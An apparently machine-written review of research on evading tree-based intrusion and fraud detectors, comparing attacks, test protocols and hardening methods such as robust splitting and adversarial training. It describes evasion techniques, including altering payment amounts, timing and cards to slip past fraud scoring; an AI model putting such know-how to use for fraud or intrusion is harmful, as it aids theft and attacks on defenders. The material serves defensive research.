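Suppose every port scan scores higher than 95% of harmless flows but lower than the top 1%. The AUROC is then at least 0.95, yet at a 1% false-positive rate the detector catches none of the scans. To catch them all, analysts would have to accept false alarms on up to 5% of harmless flows. AUROC counts detections at thresholds like that, even though no team could use them.

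### How quickly a threshold drifts

Zaro found that the false-alarm rate rose on later traffic, from 1% to 1.6% for the random forest and to 1.4% for XGBoost. On a network with a million harmless flows a day, the random forest would raise 16,000 false alarms a day and XGBoost 14,000, instead of 10,000 each.

The threshold depends only on the highest-scoring 1% of harmless flows, so it is sensitive to small changes in traffic. If 6 more harmless flows per 1,000 score above it, false alarms rise by 60%. In this test, the rise came within a week on one network. A detector that has been running for months could drift further, though Zaro's data don't measure how much.

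In the time-ordered test, average detection of held-out families fell to 69.6% for the random forest and 37.2% for XGBoost, even though the detectors raised more alarms, which should help them catch more attacks. Raising the threshold to bring false alarms back to 1% could only leave those figures unchanged or lower them further.

### The forest that fell to 27%

In June 2026, Raj, Bastian and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about trees in *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*. They trained a random forest and two neural networks to sort flows from ACI-IoT-2023, a dataset of traffic from connected devices, into 12 classes, one of them harmless. The forest classified 99.98% of unaltered flows correctly. Under FGSM with a budget of only 0.01, its accuracy fell to 26.8%, while the better neural network still classified 95.5%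 correctly.

Because a forest has no gradient, Raj and colleagues used the better neural network to calculate the changes, then tested the forest on the altered flows. In Zaro's tests, a transfer attack like this had no visible effect on the random forest, even at a budget of 0.5.

The features may explain the difference. All 30 could change, including the flow ID, source port and timestamp, which Engelen and colleagues advise removing because models can learn to use them as shortcuts. Raj and colleagues converted the timestamps to seconds and rescaled them like any other feature. If their standard deviation was one day, a budget of 0.01 would move a flow by about 14 minutes, perhaps outside the attack period. A forest that relied on such features would classify unaltered flows almost perfectly but make errors when those features changed slightly.

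That would explain both the 99.98% and the collapse, but nobody has tested it. Raj and colleagues attribute the collapse to the sharp splits of decision trees in general, which doesn't explain why Zaro's trees held up. Retraining the forest without the identifying columns would help settle the question.

The 26.8% is also not a detection rate. The forest chose the class with the most votes and had no alarm threshold. Mistaking a port scan for another kind of scan counted as an error, although a real detector would still have raised an alarm. The attack altered harmless flows too, which a real attacker would have little reason to do.

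Harmless flows made up 26.9% of the test set, so a model that called every flow harmless would have scored 26.9%. The forest's score is so close to this that it may have labeled nearly every attack harmless. But Raj and colleagues also write that the forest essentially failed to classify harmless traffic, so only a confusion matrix could show how many attacks it missed. They also acknowledge that FGSM and PGD would produce broken packets.

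### One attack fails, another succeeds

In the July 2026 study by Rajhans and Khawarey, XGBoost resisted ZOO but not Square Attack, both on phishing links and on three network datasets. The table gives accuracy averaged over budgets from 0 to 0.3. Without an attack, every model scored at least 0.964.

| Dataset | Model | ZOO | HopSkipJump | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 | Random forest | 0.806 | 0.844 | 0.184 |
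| UNSW-NB15 | XGBoost | 0.886 | 0.806 | 0.299 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | Random forest | 0.679 | 0.517 | 0.482 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | XGBoost | 0.973 | 0.516 | 0.460 |
| HIKARI-2021 | Random forest | 0.654 | 0.619 | 0.492 |
| HIKARI-2021 | XGBoost | 0.997 | 0.894 | 0.438 |

The contrast between ZOO and Square Attack on XGBoost appeared on every dataset and across five random seeds, which is good evidence that ZOO is a poor test of boosted trees. The low scores under Square Attack are weaker evidence that an intruder could evade these detectors, because the attack could change each feature independently of the others, even the protocol, which the models treat as an ordinary number.

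The study also did not fix a false-positive rate and, like the June study, measured accuracy on harmless and malicious flows together. On UNSW-NB15, the random forest's accuracy fell almost to zero at budgets above 0.167. Missed intrusions alone could not cause this, because the forest would still have classified most harmless flows correctly if they had been left unaltered. The adversarial changes must have caused false alarms too, so the accuracy figures combine both kinds of error.

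### The 2024 benchmark

Earlier work had found trees easy to evade, even when the attacks had to follow some rules. In *An Adversarial Robustness Benchmark for Enterprise Network Intrusion Detection* (2024), Vitorino, Silva and colleagues tested random forests, XGBoost, LightGBM and explainable boosting machines, which are boosted ensembles designed to be easy to interpret. They attacked these models with A2PM, which learns the usual ranges and combinations of feature values and keeps its changes within them. A2PM altered only malicious flows and had up to 15 rounds to get each one past the detector.

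| Dataset | Model | False-positive rate | Detection before attack | Detection after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017, original | Random forest | 2.76% | 88.59% | 0.01% |
| CIC-IDS2017, original | XGBoost | 2.78% | 88.94% | 0.03% |
| CIC-IDS2017, corrected | Random forest | 0.11% | 99.92% | 0.01% |
| CIC-IDS2017, corrected | XGBoost | 0.06% | 99.94% | 0.01% |
| HIKARI-2021 | Random forest | 0.01% | 71.84% | 0.01% |
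| HIKARI-2021 | XGBoost | 0.01% | 71.91% | 0.17% |

Correcting the data made the detectors look much better before the attack but hardly changed their results after it, so labelling errors can't explain why these trees failed.

The choice of features may have affected how well these detectors held up. All 24 features described timing or transmission rates, most of which an attacker can influence by sending packets faster or slower. The detectors did not use the TCP flags, window sizes or packet sizes that were available to Zaro's. Another six features described only the server's side of the connection, which an attacker can't set directly, but Vitorino and colleagues name none of the 24 as fixed.

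They also retrained the models with one altered copy of each malicious flow. On the corrected data, detection under attack rose to 99.1% for the random forest and 99.6% for XGBoost, but on HIKARI-2021 it reached only 69.5% and 44.7%. A2PM produced both the training copies and the attacks, so a different attack might have lowered detection more.

### What can explain the conflict?

The four studies made very different choices:

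| | Zaro | Raj and colleagues | Rajhans and Khawarey | Vitorino and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features that could change | 42 of 82 | All 30 | All | 24 timing and rate features, none named as fixed |
| Limit on changes | 0.2 standard deviations on a log scale | 0.01 standard deviations of the raw values | Up to 0.3 standard deviations of the raw values | Ranges and combinations learned from the data |
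| How the attack reached the trees | Scores, splits and exact search | Transfer from a neural network | Scores or decisions | Up to 15 rounds against each model |
| Threshold | Set for 1% false positives | None, the most common vote wins | No set false-positive rate | No set rate, but 0.06% to 0.11% on the corrected data |
| Measure | Detection rate | Accuracy over 12 classes | Accuracy averaged over budgets | Detection rate |

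Zaro did not run Square Attack, but the exact search covered every change that Square Attack could have made to the sampled flows within the same limits. A weak attack therefore does not explain why Zaro's trees held up.

The freedom to change every feature is probably the most important difference. With it, an attack can change the server's replies or the time of the attack, and could use any split in the trees to evade detection. A detector that uses only features the attacker controls has a similar weakness, even if the test is fair.

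The scale of the budget matters almost as much, and comparing the numbers directly is misleading. Raj and colleagues describe a budget of 0.01 as 1% of a feature's range, but on their scale it is 1% of a standard deviation. Suppose the standard deviation of a byte count is 1,000,000 because a few flows are enormous. A budget of 0.01 then allows a change of 10,000 bytes, so a flow of 500 bytes could grow to 10,500 or even have a negative size. With a budget of 0.2 on Zaro's scale and a typical factor of 1.9, the same flow could only range from 263 to 951 bytes. For small flows, the budget of 0.01 would therefore allow much larger changes than the budget of 0.2.

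The way a model stores categories can reverse the result of a test. Sirait and Triwinarko, in *Robustness of Tree-Based Machine Learning Algorithms Against Adversarial Examples*, ran a genetic attack on detectors trained on the ToN-IoT dataset. The attack never succeeded against the random forest when each category had its own column, but it succeeded 99.9% of the time when the categories were numbers on a common scale. Against XGBoost, it succeeded every time under both schemes.

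Some designs make it impossible to tell which features an attacker could change. *SHIELD-IDS* (Zaman and Shahzad, 2026) reports that an undefended random forest was only 79.5% accurate on CIC-IDS2017 under attack. The forest learned from at most 50 new features, each a mixture of the original ones, so an attack that changes one may be changing the server's replies as well as the attacker's own packets.

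Different thresholds could explain part of the gap in detection between Zaro and the 2024 benchmark. On the corrected data, the benchmark's false-positive rates were about a tenth of Zaro's or lower, and with a stricter threshold for raising an alert, an attack doesn't have to lower the detector's score as much to evade it. This alone seems unlikely to account for the difference between nearly 100% detection and nearly zero, but neither study tested its detectors at the other's false-positive rate.

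No study has varied these choices one at a time, so their relative importance is uncertain. A useful next experiment would use Zaro's public code to repeat the exact search on the same trees, first with all 82 features free to change, then with the budget on the raw scale, and finally at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

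## How well do tree-based fraud detectors hold up?

Tree ensembles look weaker in published fraud tests than in Zaro's intrusion tests. However, many of the fraud tests count records that no fraudster could produce, and the largest benchmark never tested a tree ensemble on its own against an attack restricted to valid records. Two studies that used real account histories give better evidence. In both, attackers who could choose only details such as the amount, timing and card still got many payments past the detectors.

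### One attack under three protocols

Zeng and colleagues published the benchmark FraudBench in August 2026 to measure how much a result depends on the rules of the test. They keep the data, model, budget and random seed the same and change only how the test treats invalid records. The benchmark has four public datasets:

| Dataset | Contents | Rows | Share of positives | Rules for a valid record |
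|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCFD | Card payments | 284,807 | 0.17% | None, because the features are anonymised |
| IEEE-CIS | Online payments | 590,540 | 3.5% | One value per category, no negative amounts or counts |
| Lending Club | Loans, some of which defaulted | 1,340,968 | 20.0% | Instalment formula, open accounts no more than total accounts, one loan term |
| Sparkov | Simulated card payments | 1,296,675 | 0.6% | One value per category, limits on amount and location |

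Zeng and colleagues sampled 10% of the rows and kept a fifth of those for testing. That leaves only about ten frauds in the CCFD test set, so the CCFD results vary widely from one seed to the next.

They tested XGBoost, a neural network, and a mixed model that averages the fraud probabilities from XGBoost, the neural network and logistic regression. Each attack runs under up to three protocols:

- **Unconstrained:** the attack can change every feature independently, and every altered record counts.
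- **Filtered:** the attack runs in the same way, but the test then discards altered records that break a rule.
- **Built-in:** the attack repairs the record after every step so that it keeps to the rules. A stricter version also freezes the features that an attacker cannot change.

The Lending Club data show why the last two differ. A loan's monthly instalment follows from the amount borrowed L, the monthly interest rate r and the number of months t:

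instalment = L × r(1 + r)^t / [(1 + r)^t − 1]

A loan of 10,000 over 36 months at 1% a month has an instalment of 332.14. If an attack lowers the amount to 8,000, the instalment has to fall to 265.71. An unconstrained attack changes the amount, rate, term and instalment separately, so the instalment will almost never match the other three. The filter then discards the record, even though a real applicant could get a valid one by asking for 8,000. The built-in protocol instead overwrites the instalment with the value from the formula after every step.

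### What changed when the attack followed the rules

The main attack in the benchmark is CAPGD, a gradient attack from Simonetto and colleagues, so the results below are for the neural network, not XGBoost. They are averages over three seeds, with an attack budget of 0.1 on the rescaled features.

| Dataset | Measure | No attack | Unconstrained | Filtered | Built-in | Built-in, with frozen features |
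|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | PR-AUC | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.306 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Lending Club | Feasible evasions | – | 3.7 | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| IEEE-CIS | PR-AUC | 0.433 | 0.075 | 0.433 | 0.079 | 0.412 |
| IEEE-CIS | Feasible evasions | – | 0 | 0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Sparkov | PR-AUC | 0.626 | 0.005 | 0.626 | 0.440 | 0.501 |
| Sparkov | Feasible evasions | – | 0 | 0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

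On Lending Club, the attack that ignored the rules left an average of 3.7 feasible evasions after filtering, while the attack that followed the rules and left the frozen features alone found 2,832.3 against the same network. The filtered count was low because an attack that ignores the rules rarely obeys them by chance. A tester who relied on that count would have wrongly concluded that the network was almost impossible to evade.

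The filtered PR-AUC is misleading too. On IEEE-CIS and Sparkov, almost no altered records passed the filter, so there was almost nothing left to score. Yet the reported PR-AUC matches the score without an attack to three decimal places, presumably because the test replaced the discarded records with the originals. If so, the filtered score mostly measures how well a model performs without an attack.

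Zeng and colleagues' counts of feasible evasions include every valid record whose classification changed, in either direction, so some of the 2,832.3 could be sound loans that the attack made look bad.

The attack also can't change a category under the built-in protocol on IEEE-CIS and Sparkov. With a budget of 0.1, the column that holds a 1 can fall only to 0.9, and the other columns can rise only to 0.1. The repair step then assigns the 1 to the largest column, which is always the column that held it originally. These results therefore cover an attacker who adjusts numbers slightly, but not one who pays with a different type of card.

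### Why freezing features had opposite effects

Freezing the features that an attacker cannot change reduced evasions on IEEE-CIS from 93.7 to 4.3 but increased them on Lending Club from 2,071.0 to 2,832.3. The increase seems odd, because the attacker had fewer options.

Zeng and colleagues attribute the fall in PR-AUC on IEEE-CIS to the network's reliance on features that the payment company controls. When the attack could no longer change those features, PR-AUC recovered to 0.412, close to the 0.433 without an attack.

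On Lending Club, borrowers can influence features that matter to the model, such as the loan amount and their stated income. Freezing the other features didn't make the attack more powerful. Before freezing, 2,071 of the changed classifications came from valid records. These were 73.2% of the total, so the attack changed about 2,829 classifications in all. After freezing, it changed 2,832, all from valid records.

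Freezing therefore made the same number of successful changes valid. The repair step corrected the instalment but did not enforce every other rule. For example, an attack could still raise a borrower's number of open accounts above their total number of accounts. Both numbers come from credit records, so freezing those records probably prevented this.

### How XGBoost did

The benchmark tests XGBoost mainly with Square Attack, which changes random groups of features and needs only the model's score. The table gives PR-AUC under that attack. For comparison, random ranking would have a PR-AUC of about 0.0017 on CCFD, 0.035 on IEEE-CIS, 0.20 on Lending Club and 0.006 on Sparkov.

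| Dataset | Protocol | XGBoost | Neural network | Mixed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCFD | Either | 0.774 | 0.651 | 0.728 |
| IEEE-CIS | Unconstrained | 0.037 | 0.109 | 0.063 |
| IEEE-CIS | Filtered | 0.548 | 0.432 | 0.516 |
| Lending Club | Unconstrained | 0.179 | 0.121 | 0.139 |
| Lending Club | Filtered | 0.360 | 0.305 | 0.367 |
| Sparkov | Unconstrained | 0.109 | 0.003 | 0.074 |
| Sparkov | Filtered | 0.678 | 0.625 | 0.507 |

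On IEEE-CIS, the unconstrained attack left XGBoost with a PR-AUC of 0.037, no better than random ranking, compared with 0.548 after filtering. Filtering also moved XGBoost from last place among the models to first. On Lending Club, first place moved from XGBoost to the mixed model, but by a margin of only 0.007.

Neither ranking is a reliable guide for a bank choosing a model. On IEEE-CIS, only 3.2% of the records from the attack on XGBoost were valid, so XGBoost's score of 0.037 mostly reflects impossible payments. If the test replaced the invalid records with the originals, the score of 0.548 is roughly what XGBoost would get without an attack.

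The built-in protocol would have been more informative, but Zeng and colleagues ran Square Attack only with the other two, so XGBoost never faced an attack that followed the rules. The closest result is for the mixed model, which includes XGBoost. Its PR-AUC on IEEE-CIS was only 0.030 when the rules were built in and some features were frozen. This suggests XGBoost may be vulnerable too, but we can't tell from it how XGBoost would do alone.

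The missing test is feasible. A search that tries values on both sides of each split could recompute the instalment before scoring each candidate. Exact search could also handle the formula if the rate and term were fixed, because the instalment would then be a constant multiple of the loan amount.

On CCFD, XGBoost's PR-AUC was 0.774 under Square Attack but only 0.002 under HopSkipJump, which uses only the model's decisions. HopSkipJump searches for the smallest change that alters a decision and sets no fixed limit on its size, so larger changes may account for some of the gap. Even so, the Square Attack result is not evidence that XGBoost is robust.

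The benchmark also included tests of defences on the neural network. Adversarial training, which adds attacked records to the training data, raised PR-AUC under the strictest protocol from 0.105 to 0.316 on Lending Club, from 0.412 to 0.453 on IEEE-CIS and from 0.501 to 0.577 on Sparkov. Clipping unusually large or small values before scoring did not reliably help.

### Attacks that aim at the right threshold

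An earlier study, *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues, 2021), shows how a small mistake in the attack code can make a fraud detector look perfect. Cartella and colleagues trained XGBoost on German Credit, a public set of 1,000 loan applications, and treated the 300 rejected ones as fraud. They set the threshold low, at 0.192, because missing a fraud is usually worse than raising a false alarm.

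Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump and ZOO, three attacks from a standard software library, never evaded the detector. The library used a threshold of 0.5, so it counted an application with a score of 0.275 as accepted and stopped, although the real detector would still have rejected it.

Once Cartella and colleagues gave the attacks the real threshold, all three succeeded on every application. ZOO also needed a new loss function, because the original one reached its minimum as soon as the score fell to 0.5. They replaced it with

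loss = max(s − τ, −ν)

where s is the fraud score, τ is the threshold and ν sets how far below the threshold the attack should aim.

Many of the resulting values were impossible, including 87.0% of those from HopSkipJump. Cartella and colleagues added rules to correct them and kept four features fixed, including age and credit history. The attacks still succeeded every time. In one case, changing only the status of the applicant's current account lowered the score from 0.275 to 0.127.

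They also assumed that human reviewers would check 10 of the 20 features, and made the attack penalize changes to those features more heavily. The number of checked fields that Boundary Attack altered fell from 592 to 214 across the 82 applications.

The 100% success rate isn't surprising, because the attacks were designed to keep changes small but had no fixed limit on their size. The lack of a limit may also explain why ZOO worked here, although Rajhans and Khawarey found it almost useless against XGBoost. The detector could not have been made much stricter, because its precision of 42.5% implies that it already flagged about half of the good applications.

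Cartella and colleagues also tried their attacks on a real production system, which few other studies have done. They used a substitute model to prepare 44 altered fraudulent transactions and submitted them. The system gave 35 of them a lower risk score than the originals and accepted 6 of the 44 (13.6%) without human review.

The trial had only 44 attempts, so the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 27%. Cartella and colleagues give no details of the system for confidentiality reasons, so it may not have been a tree ensemble. But the trial shows that an attack prepared elsewhere can get past a detector in real use, and that it may succeed far less often there than in the laboratory.

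### Transfer from a simpler model

Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report a much higher transfer rate in *Foe for Fraud*. They used FGSM to attack a logistic regression model trained on the CCFD card data, and the model's recall fell from 0.92 to 0.56. A random forest then missed 34 (94%) of the 36 frauds that had evaded the logistic regression model.

That 94% applies only to frauds that had already fooled the first model. The test set should contain about 98 frauds, so the 34 are roughly a third of them. Fok and colleagues did not test the forest on the other altered frauds.

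The changes were also large and had no clear meaning. Of the dataset's 30 features, 28 are anonymous mixtures of the original ones. The attack moved every feature by 2.2, whatever its scale. In the example Fok and colleagues print, the time shifted by 2.2 seconds, the amount fell from 19.73 to 17.53, and one anonymous feature rose from −3.46 to −1.26. Nobody can say what a fraudster would have to do to cause that last change, or whether it is possible.

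The study shows that a random forest can make the same mistakes as a very different model when an attacker can change every input feature. We can't infer from this how often a real fraudster could exploit those mistakes.

### When the fraudster cannot control the history

Researchers can use simulated payments to test how much a detector gains from features the fraudster can't control. *FRAUD-RLA* used a simulator that keeps the payment, the customer's history and the payment terminal's history separate. The table gives the average success rate of its trial-and-error attack over 4,000 payments.

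| Features the attack cannot control or see | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 89% |
| Terminal's history | 53% | 91% |
| Customer's history | 74% | 92% |
| Both histories | 28% | 97% |

Without an attack, the two models performed almost identically, with a recall of 0.82 for the forest and 0.81 for the network. An attack that could control neither history raised the forest's miss rate only from 18% to about 28%. The network failed almost completely. With control of every feature, a simpler attack that imitated genuine payments did even better against the forest, getting 86% of frauds through.

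These figures probably overstate how well the forest would hold up in practice. It was trained on equal numbers of fraudulent and legitimate payments, and its precision of 0.95 implies a false-positive rate of about 4%. A bank would need a higher threshold to reduce false positives, and that would make the forest easier to evade.

Carminati and colleagues tested detectors on real transfers and customer histories, but with synthetic frauds. The attacker has malware on the victim's device and screens each fraud with a substitute model, as in the later poisoning experiments by Paladini and colleagues. The malware reveals a month of past transfers, and the attacker chooses the amount and time of each fraud. The detectors flag the 1% of transfers with the highest scores. The ranges cover three strategies, from 20 thefts of €2,500 per victim to five of €15,000.

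| Measure | Random forest | XGBoost | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted frauds that passed, attacker without knowledge of the detector | 60–63% | 80–87% | 98–100% |
| Victims for whom the detector caught the attack | 68–93% | 26–69% | 0–5% |
| Planned frauds that an attacker with full knowledge could submit | 31–39% | 57–73% | 97–100% |

The second row matters because an attack usually involves several frauds. The random forest missed about six in ten frauds but still caught most attackers before they had finished stealing from a victim. XGBoost was easier to evade, as it was in the poisoning experiments.

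An attacker with full knowledge was never caught, because they could test each fraud on an exact copy of the detector and submit only those that passed. The detector could still limit the damage by letting fewer frauds pass. With the most lucrative strategy, this attacker stole €7.7 million when the bank used the random forest, €17.6 million with XGBoost and €23.2 million with logistic regression.

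### Altering the payment and updating its history

*Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, from Feedzai, is the study closest to a bank's real conditions, and it covers both an attack and a defence. The data come from a payment processing network and include about 34 million online card payments, 1.2% of them fraudulent. A LightGBM model with about 250 features, which experts had designed for a production system, was trained on ten weeks of payments and tested on the last six weeks. Without an attack, it detected 58% of fraud at a false-positive rate of 1%.

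The attack changes only what a fraudster could change, then updates the features that depend on it. Suppose a card's spending over the past hour totals 1,200, including the current payment of 100. If the attack lowers that payment to 50, the hourly total must fall to 1,150. Ratios and averages based on the total change too.

Moving a payment in time changes which earlier payments fall within the hour, day or week before it, so the Feedzai researchers estimate the new totals. For busy groups, such as all payments to a large online shop, they look up the average value at the new time. For groups with few payments, such as those on one card, they train a model to predict the new values. They drop the features they can't estimate well, which does not noticeably weaken the detector.

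Each change has a cost, which the researchers based on interviews with fraud experts:

| Change | Cost |
|---|---|
| Network details, such as the IP address | 3 |
| Location | 4 |
| Time, by up to a week | Up to 18 |
| Amount, from 2% to five times the original | Up to 26 |
| New card number, same card details | 33 |
| Completely different card | 49 |

Making every change at its maximum, with a completely different card, has a cost of 100. The costs are relative and illustrative, so they can't be converted into money.

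Random search, with 500 tries per payment, got between 20% and 80% of the attacked frauds past the detector, depending on the budget. Changing the card was particularly effective because it resets the card history. In the three-tree detector example, the payment of 620 is the card's fifth in an hour. On a fresh card it would be the first, and its score would fall from 4 to 1 with the amount unchanged.

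A greedy search that tried every feature at each step and kept the best change beat random search at nearly every budget. But it used the detector's score, which a fraudster normally can't see. Random search better indicates what a fraudster could achieve without the score, although nobody could make 500 attempts with one stolen card.

To defend the model, the researchers attacked 5% of the frauds in the training data, retrained the model with the altered versions, and repeated this until its performance stopped improving. They measured performance as the average detection rate over false-positive rates from 0 to 1%. The original model scored 0.42 without an attack.

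Moderately strong attacks reduced the original model's performance by about 30%, and very aggressive ones left it no better than guessing. Adversarial training prevented most of this damage, but it also lowered performance without an attack by 4% to 7%, from 0.42 to roughly 0.39 or 0.40.

Training against attackers with larger budgets did not always help. A model trained against attacks with a budget of 30, which is too little to switch to another card, withstood small attacks better than models trained against larger budgets. A bank that expects fraudsters to have many stolen cards would therefore want different training from one that expects them mainly to vary the transaction amount.

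The defence was trained and tested against the same kind of search, so a different attack might do more damage. The attack alters each payment separately and doesn't track how each change affects the fraudster's later payments. But the test used real frauds and a low false-positive rate, and it updated the history, which no test on the public datasets did.

### What public fraud data cannot show

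The Feedzai experiment is hard to repeat with public data. To test the history-based features that Lunghi and colleagues describe, a researcher needs to know what each feature means and have the payments it was calculated from.

To protect customers, the publishers of the CCFD data replaced every feature except time and amount with anonymous mixtures, so a tester can't write rules for them or decide which ones a fraudster could change. *FRAUD-RLA* had to choose the controllable features at random. When its attack controlled a quarter of the features, it got 64% to 69% of payments past the random forest, compared with 28% in the simulation with both histories out of reach. The attack may have done better on the CCFD data only because the random choice gave it features that no fraudster could control.

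IEEE-CIS has some recognisable fields, such as transaction amount and card type, but many others are opaque. If an attack changes the amount, the tester doesn't know which opaque features should change with it. The strictest version of FraudBench takes the cautious option and freezes them. This can make the attacker look weaker than they are, because a real change in the amount might also change some of those features.

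Lending Club has clear features and rules, but it records loan defaults, and most of these borrowers probably never tried to fool a model. The contrast between 3.7 and 2,832.3 is therefore good evidence about how to run a test, but not about fraud.

Simulated data avoid the privacy problem, but the simulator's designers decide what fraud looks like. In the *FRAUD-RLA* simulator, independent processes generate the customers' and terminals' features, so the attack did not benefit from seeing a history it could not control. In real payments, a customer's history is a good guide to which amounts will look normal.

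Even when the data include each card's history, sampling can destroy it. FraudBench keeps 10% of the rows, so about five of a card's 50 payments would remain, and any count or total computed from them would be wrong. Feedzai instead sampled whole cards, keeping every card with a fraud and 5% of the others, so each remaining card had all its payments. A bank can do the same with its own data, but it can rarely publish the result in a form others can check.

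## Can the trees be hardened, and at what cost in false alarms?

Retraining made Feedzai's detector harder to evade but slightly worse at catching unaltered fraud. Defenders can also train trees whose splits allow for an attacker's changes, prevent the score from falling when certain features rise, or leave the trees unchanged and check each new input for signs of evasion. Most of these methods make evasion harder in tests, but they often raise more false alarms, which several of the studies did not measure.

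### Splits that allow for the attacker's move

An ordinary tree chooses the split that best separates the training examples as they stand. Robust splitting assumes that the attacker will move every example that can cross a split, in whatever way mixes the classes most, and chooses the split that is best after those moves.

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with six examples on one feature, which is easier to decrease than to increase. The first four belong to one class and the last two to the other. The ordinary split, between the fourth and fifth, is 100% accurate without an attack. An attacker can move the examples on either side across it, which reduces its accuracy to 66.6%. A split between the third and fourth examples misclassifies the fourth, but no example can be moved across it, so its accuracy is 83.3% with or without an attack.

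Some invented values show how their training algorithm finds the second split. Suppose that four legitimate payments have values of 10, 20, 30 and 60, that two frauds have values of 65 and 90, and that any value can fall by up to 10 or rise by up to 5. The algorithm works as follows:

1. It sorts the examples and takes the midpoint between two neighbours as a candidate split, for instance 62.5.
2. It finds the examples that could cross the candidate. Here they are 60 and 65.
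3. It leaves the other examples where they are, so 10, 20 and 30 go left and 90 goes right.
4. It takes the uncertain examples one at a time and puts each on the side that gives the higher impurity. The legitimate 60 goes right, next to a fraud, and the fraudulent 65 goes left.
5. It calculates the gain from the resulting groups, then repeats the process for every candidate and every feature.

Before the split, the Gini impurity is 0.444. After the attacker's moves, splitting at 62.5 leaves an average impurity of 0.417, a gain of only 0.028. No example can cross 45, so splitting there leaves an impurity of 0.222, a gain of 0.222. The algorithm therefore chooses 45. An ordinary algorithm would calculate a gain of 0.444 for 62.5 and choose that.

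With n uncertain examples there are 2^n possible arrangements, too many to check for every candidate split. The newer algorithm places the examples one at a time, which is fast but may miss the worst arrangement. An earlier method, published by Hongge Chen and others in 2019, checks only four cases: no attack, all uncertain examples on the left, all on the right, and each on the opposite side from where it started. On four benchmark datasets, the newer algorithm found a more damaging arrangement than the earlier method for 88% to 99.7% of the candidate splits.

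The six payments also show where the extra false alarms come from. The split at 45 catches both frauds even after the attacker alters them, but it flags one of the four legitimate payments when nobody is attacking. The ordinary split raises no false alarms on unaltered payments but misses one of the two frauds under attack.

Its 66.6% also reflects an error that a fraudster would rarely want to cause, because the attacker moves the legitimate payment of 60 too. If only the frauds can move, the two splits are equally accurate under attack. Chen and colleagues' method lets a defender hold legitimate examples fixed, but in their main experiment these could move as far as the malicious ones.

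### Results of cost-aware training

That experiment used the Twitter data, with 295,870 examples for training and 126,802 for testing. Chen and colleagues trained XGBoost models with limits based on their cost ratings, then used exact search to find the lowest-cost evasion of each model. An evasion's cost is the total change it makes to the rescaled features, weighted by feature and direction. The table shows five of their 23 models.

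| Model | Average cost of evasion | Accuracy | False-positive rate | Detection at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.010 | 99.4% | 0.9% | 99.7% |
| Cost-based limits, up to 0.08 | 0.099 | 98.2% | 2.1% | 96.1% |
| Cost-based limits, up to 0.12 | 0.106 | 96.5% | 4.1% | 79.5% |
| Same limit for all features, 0.03 | 0.080 | 96.6% | 5.5% | 81.8% |
| Same limit for all features, 0.1 | 0.156 | 91.9% | 12.0% | 69.3% |

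The headline result, a 10.6-fold increase in the cost of evasion, comes from the model with limits up to 0.12. The model with limits up to 0.08 looks like a much better choice because it raises the cost 9.9-fold with half the false positives, and it detects far more spam at a 1% false-positive rate. A uniform limit of 0.1 raises the cost of evasion further still, but its 12% false-positive rate is too high for most purposes.

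Wider limits did not reliably help. With cost-based limits up to 0.32, the cost of evasion fell to 0.034 and the false-positive rate rose to 9.6%.

Some of the improvement may not come from the new splits. The hardened models had 150 trees up to 24 tests deep, while the ordinary model had 30 trees up to 8 deep. The models also had different false-positive rates when Chen and colleagues measured the cost of evasion. A defender could make the ordinary model harder to evade by lowering its threshold until it too flagged 4.1% of legitimate links. Chen and colleagues do not report the cost of evasion at that lower threshold, so the benefit of the new splits at equal false-positive rates is unknown.

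They also trained models on the four benchmark datasets, with the same limit for every feature. For boosted trees, the average size of the smallest change needed to evade the model grew by a factor of 1.7 to 5.5. On cod-rna, a genetics dataset, it nearly doubled from 0.034 to 0.066, but the false-positive rate rose from 2.57% to 7.38% and accuracy fell from 96.5% to 89.6%.

A falling false-positive rate can also be a bad sign. On ijcnn1, a dataset about misfires in a physical system, hardening a random forest cut its false-positive rate from 1.50% to 0.08% and nearly quadrupled the smallest input change needed to evade it. But the false-positive rate fell because the forest seldom predicted the rare class, and its AUC was only 0.749.

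### Treant and GROOT

Training builds a tree one split at a time, but the attacker sees the finished tree. A split that was robust when the algorithm chose it may become less robust once later splits give the attacker a better option.

*TREANT* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2019) presents an algorithm that prevents this. It illustrates the problem with seven training examples whose correct values are −2, −1, 0, 2, 2, 2 and 2. The attacker can push the example with value 0 across the first split. The error is the sum of the squared differences between outputs and correct values.

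| Tree | Outputs | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary first split | −1 on the left, 2 on the right | 5.00 |
| Robust first split | −1.5 on the left, 1.6 on the right | 3.70 |
| Second split added on the right | −1.5, then 1 or 2 | 3.75 |
| Second split added with a constraint | −1.5, then 1.5 or 2 | 3.00 |

After the robust first split, the attacker's best move is to push the example to the right, which gives an error of 1.6² = 2.56. The second split lowers the output there to 1. The attacker then does better by leaving the example on the left, where the error is 1.5² = 2.25, and the total error rises even though the tree has grown. Treant therefore requires the error on the right to stay at or above 2.25, so that the attacker gains nothing by switching to the left. Calzavara and colleagues call this property attack invariance.

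Treant also sets the two outputs of each split to allow for the attacker's best response, counting the larger of the two possible errors for each uncertain example. For common error measures, standard numerical methods can then find the best outputs without listing every way the uncertain examples could be divided between the two sides.

Calzavara and colleagues ran one test on the records of 30,000 credit-card customers, 22% of whom defaulted. The attacker can make only certain changes, such as making a repayment look one month less late, and each change uses up part of a limited budget. At the largest budget, a forest of Treant trees had an AUC of 0.744 under attack, compared with 0.622 for adversarial boosting, which trains on attacked examples, and 0.613 for Hongge Chen's method. Performance without an attack fell slightly. Accuracy is a poor measure here, since a model that never predicted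 a default would reach 78%, about the same as adversarial boosting under attack. The paper includes no false-positive rates or training times.

GROOT, an algorithm by Vos and Verwer (2021), is much faster because it directly calculates the best split under attack instead of running a numerical optimisation for each candidate. However, it considers each split on its own.

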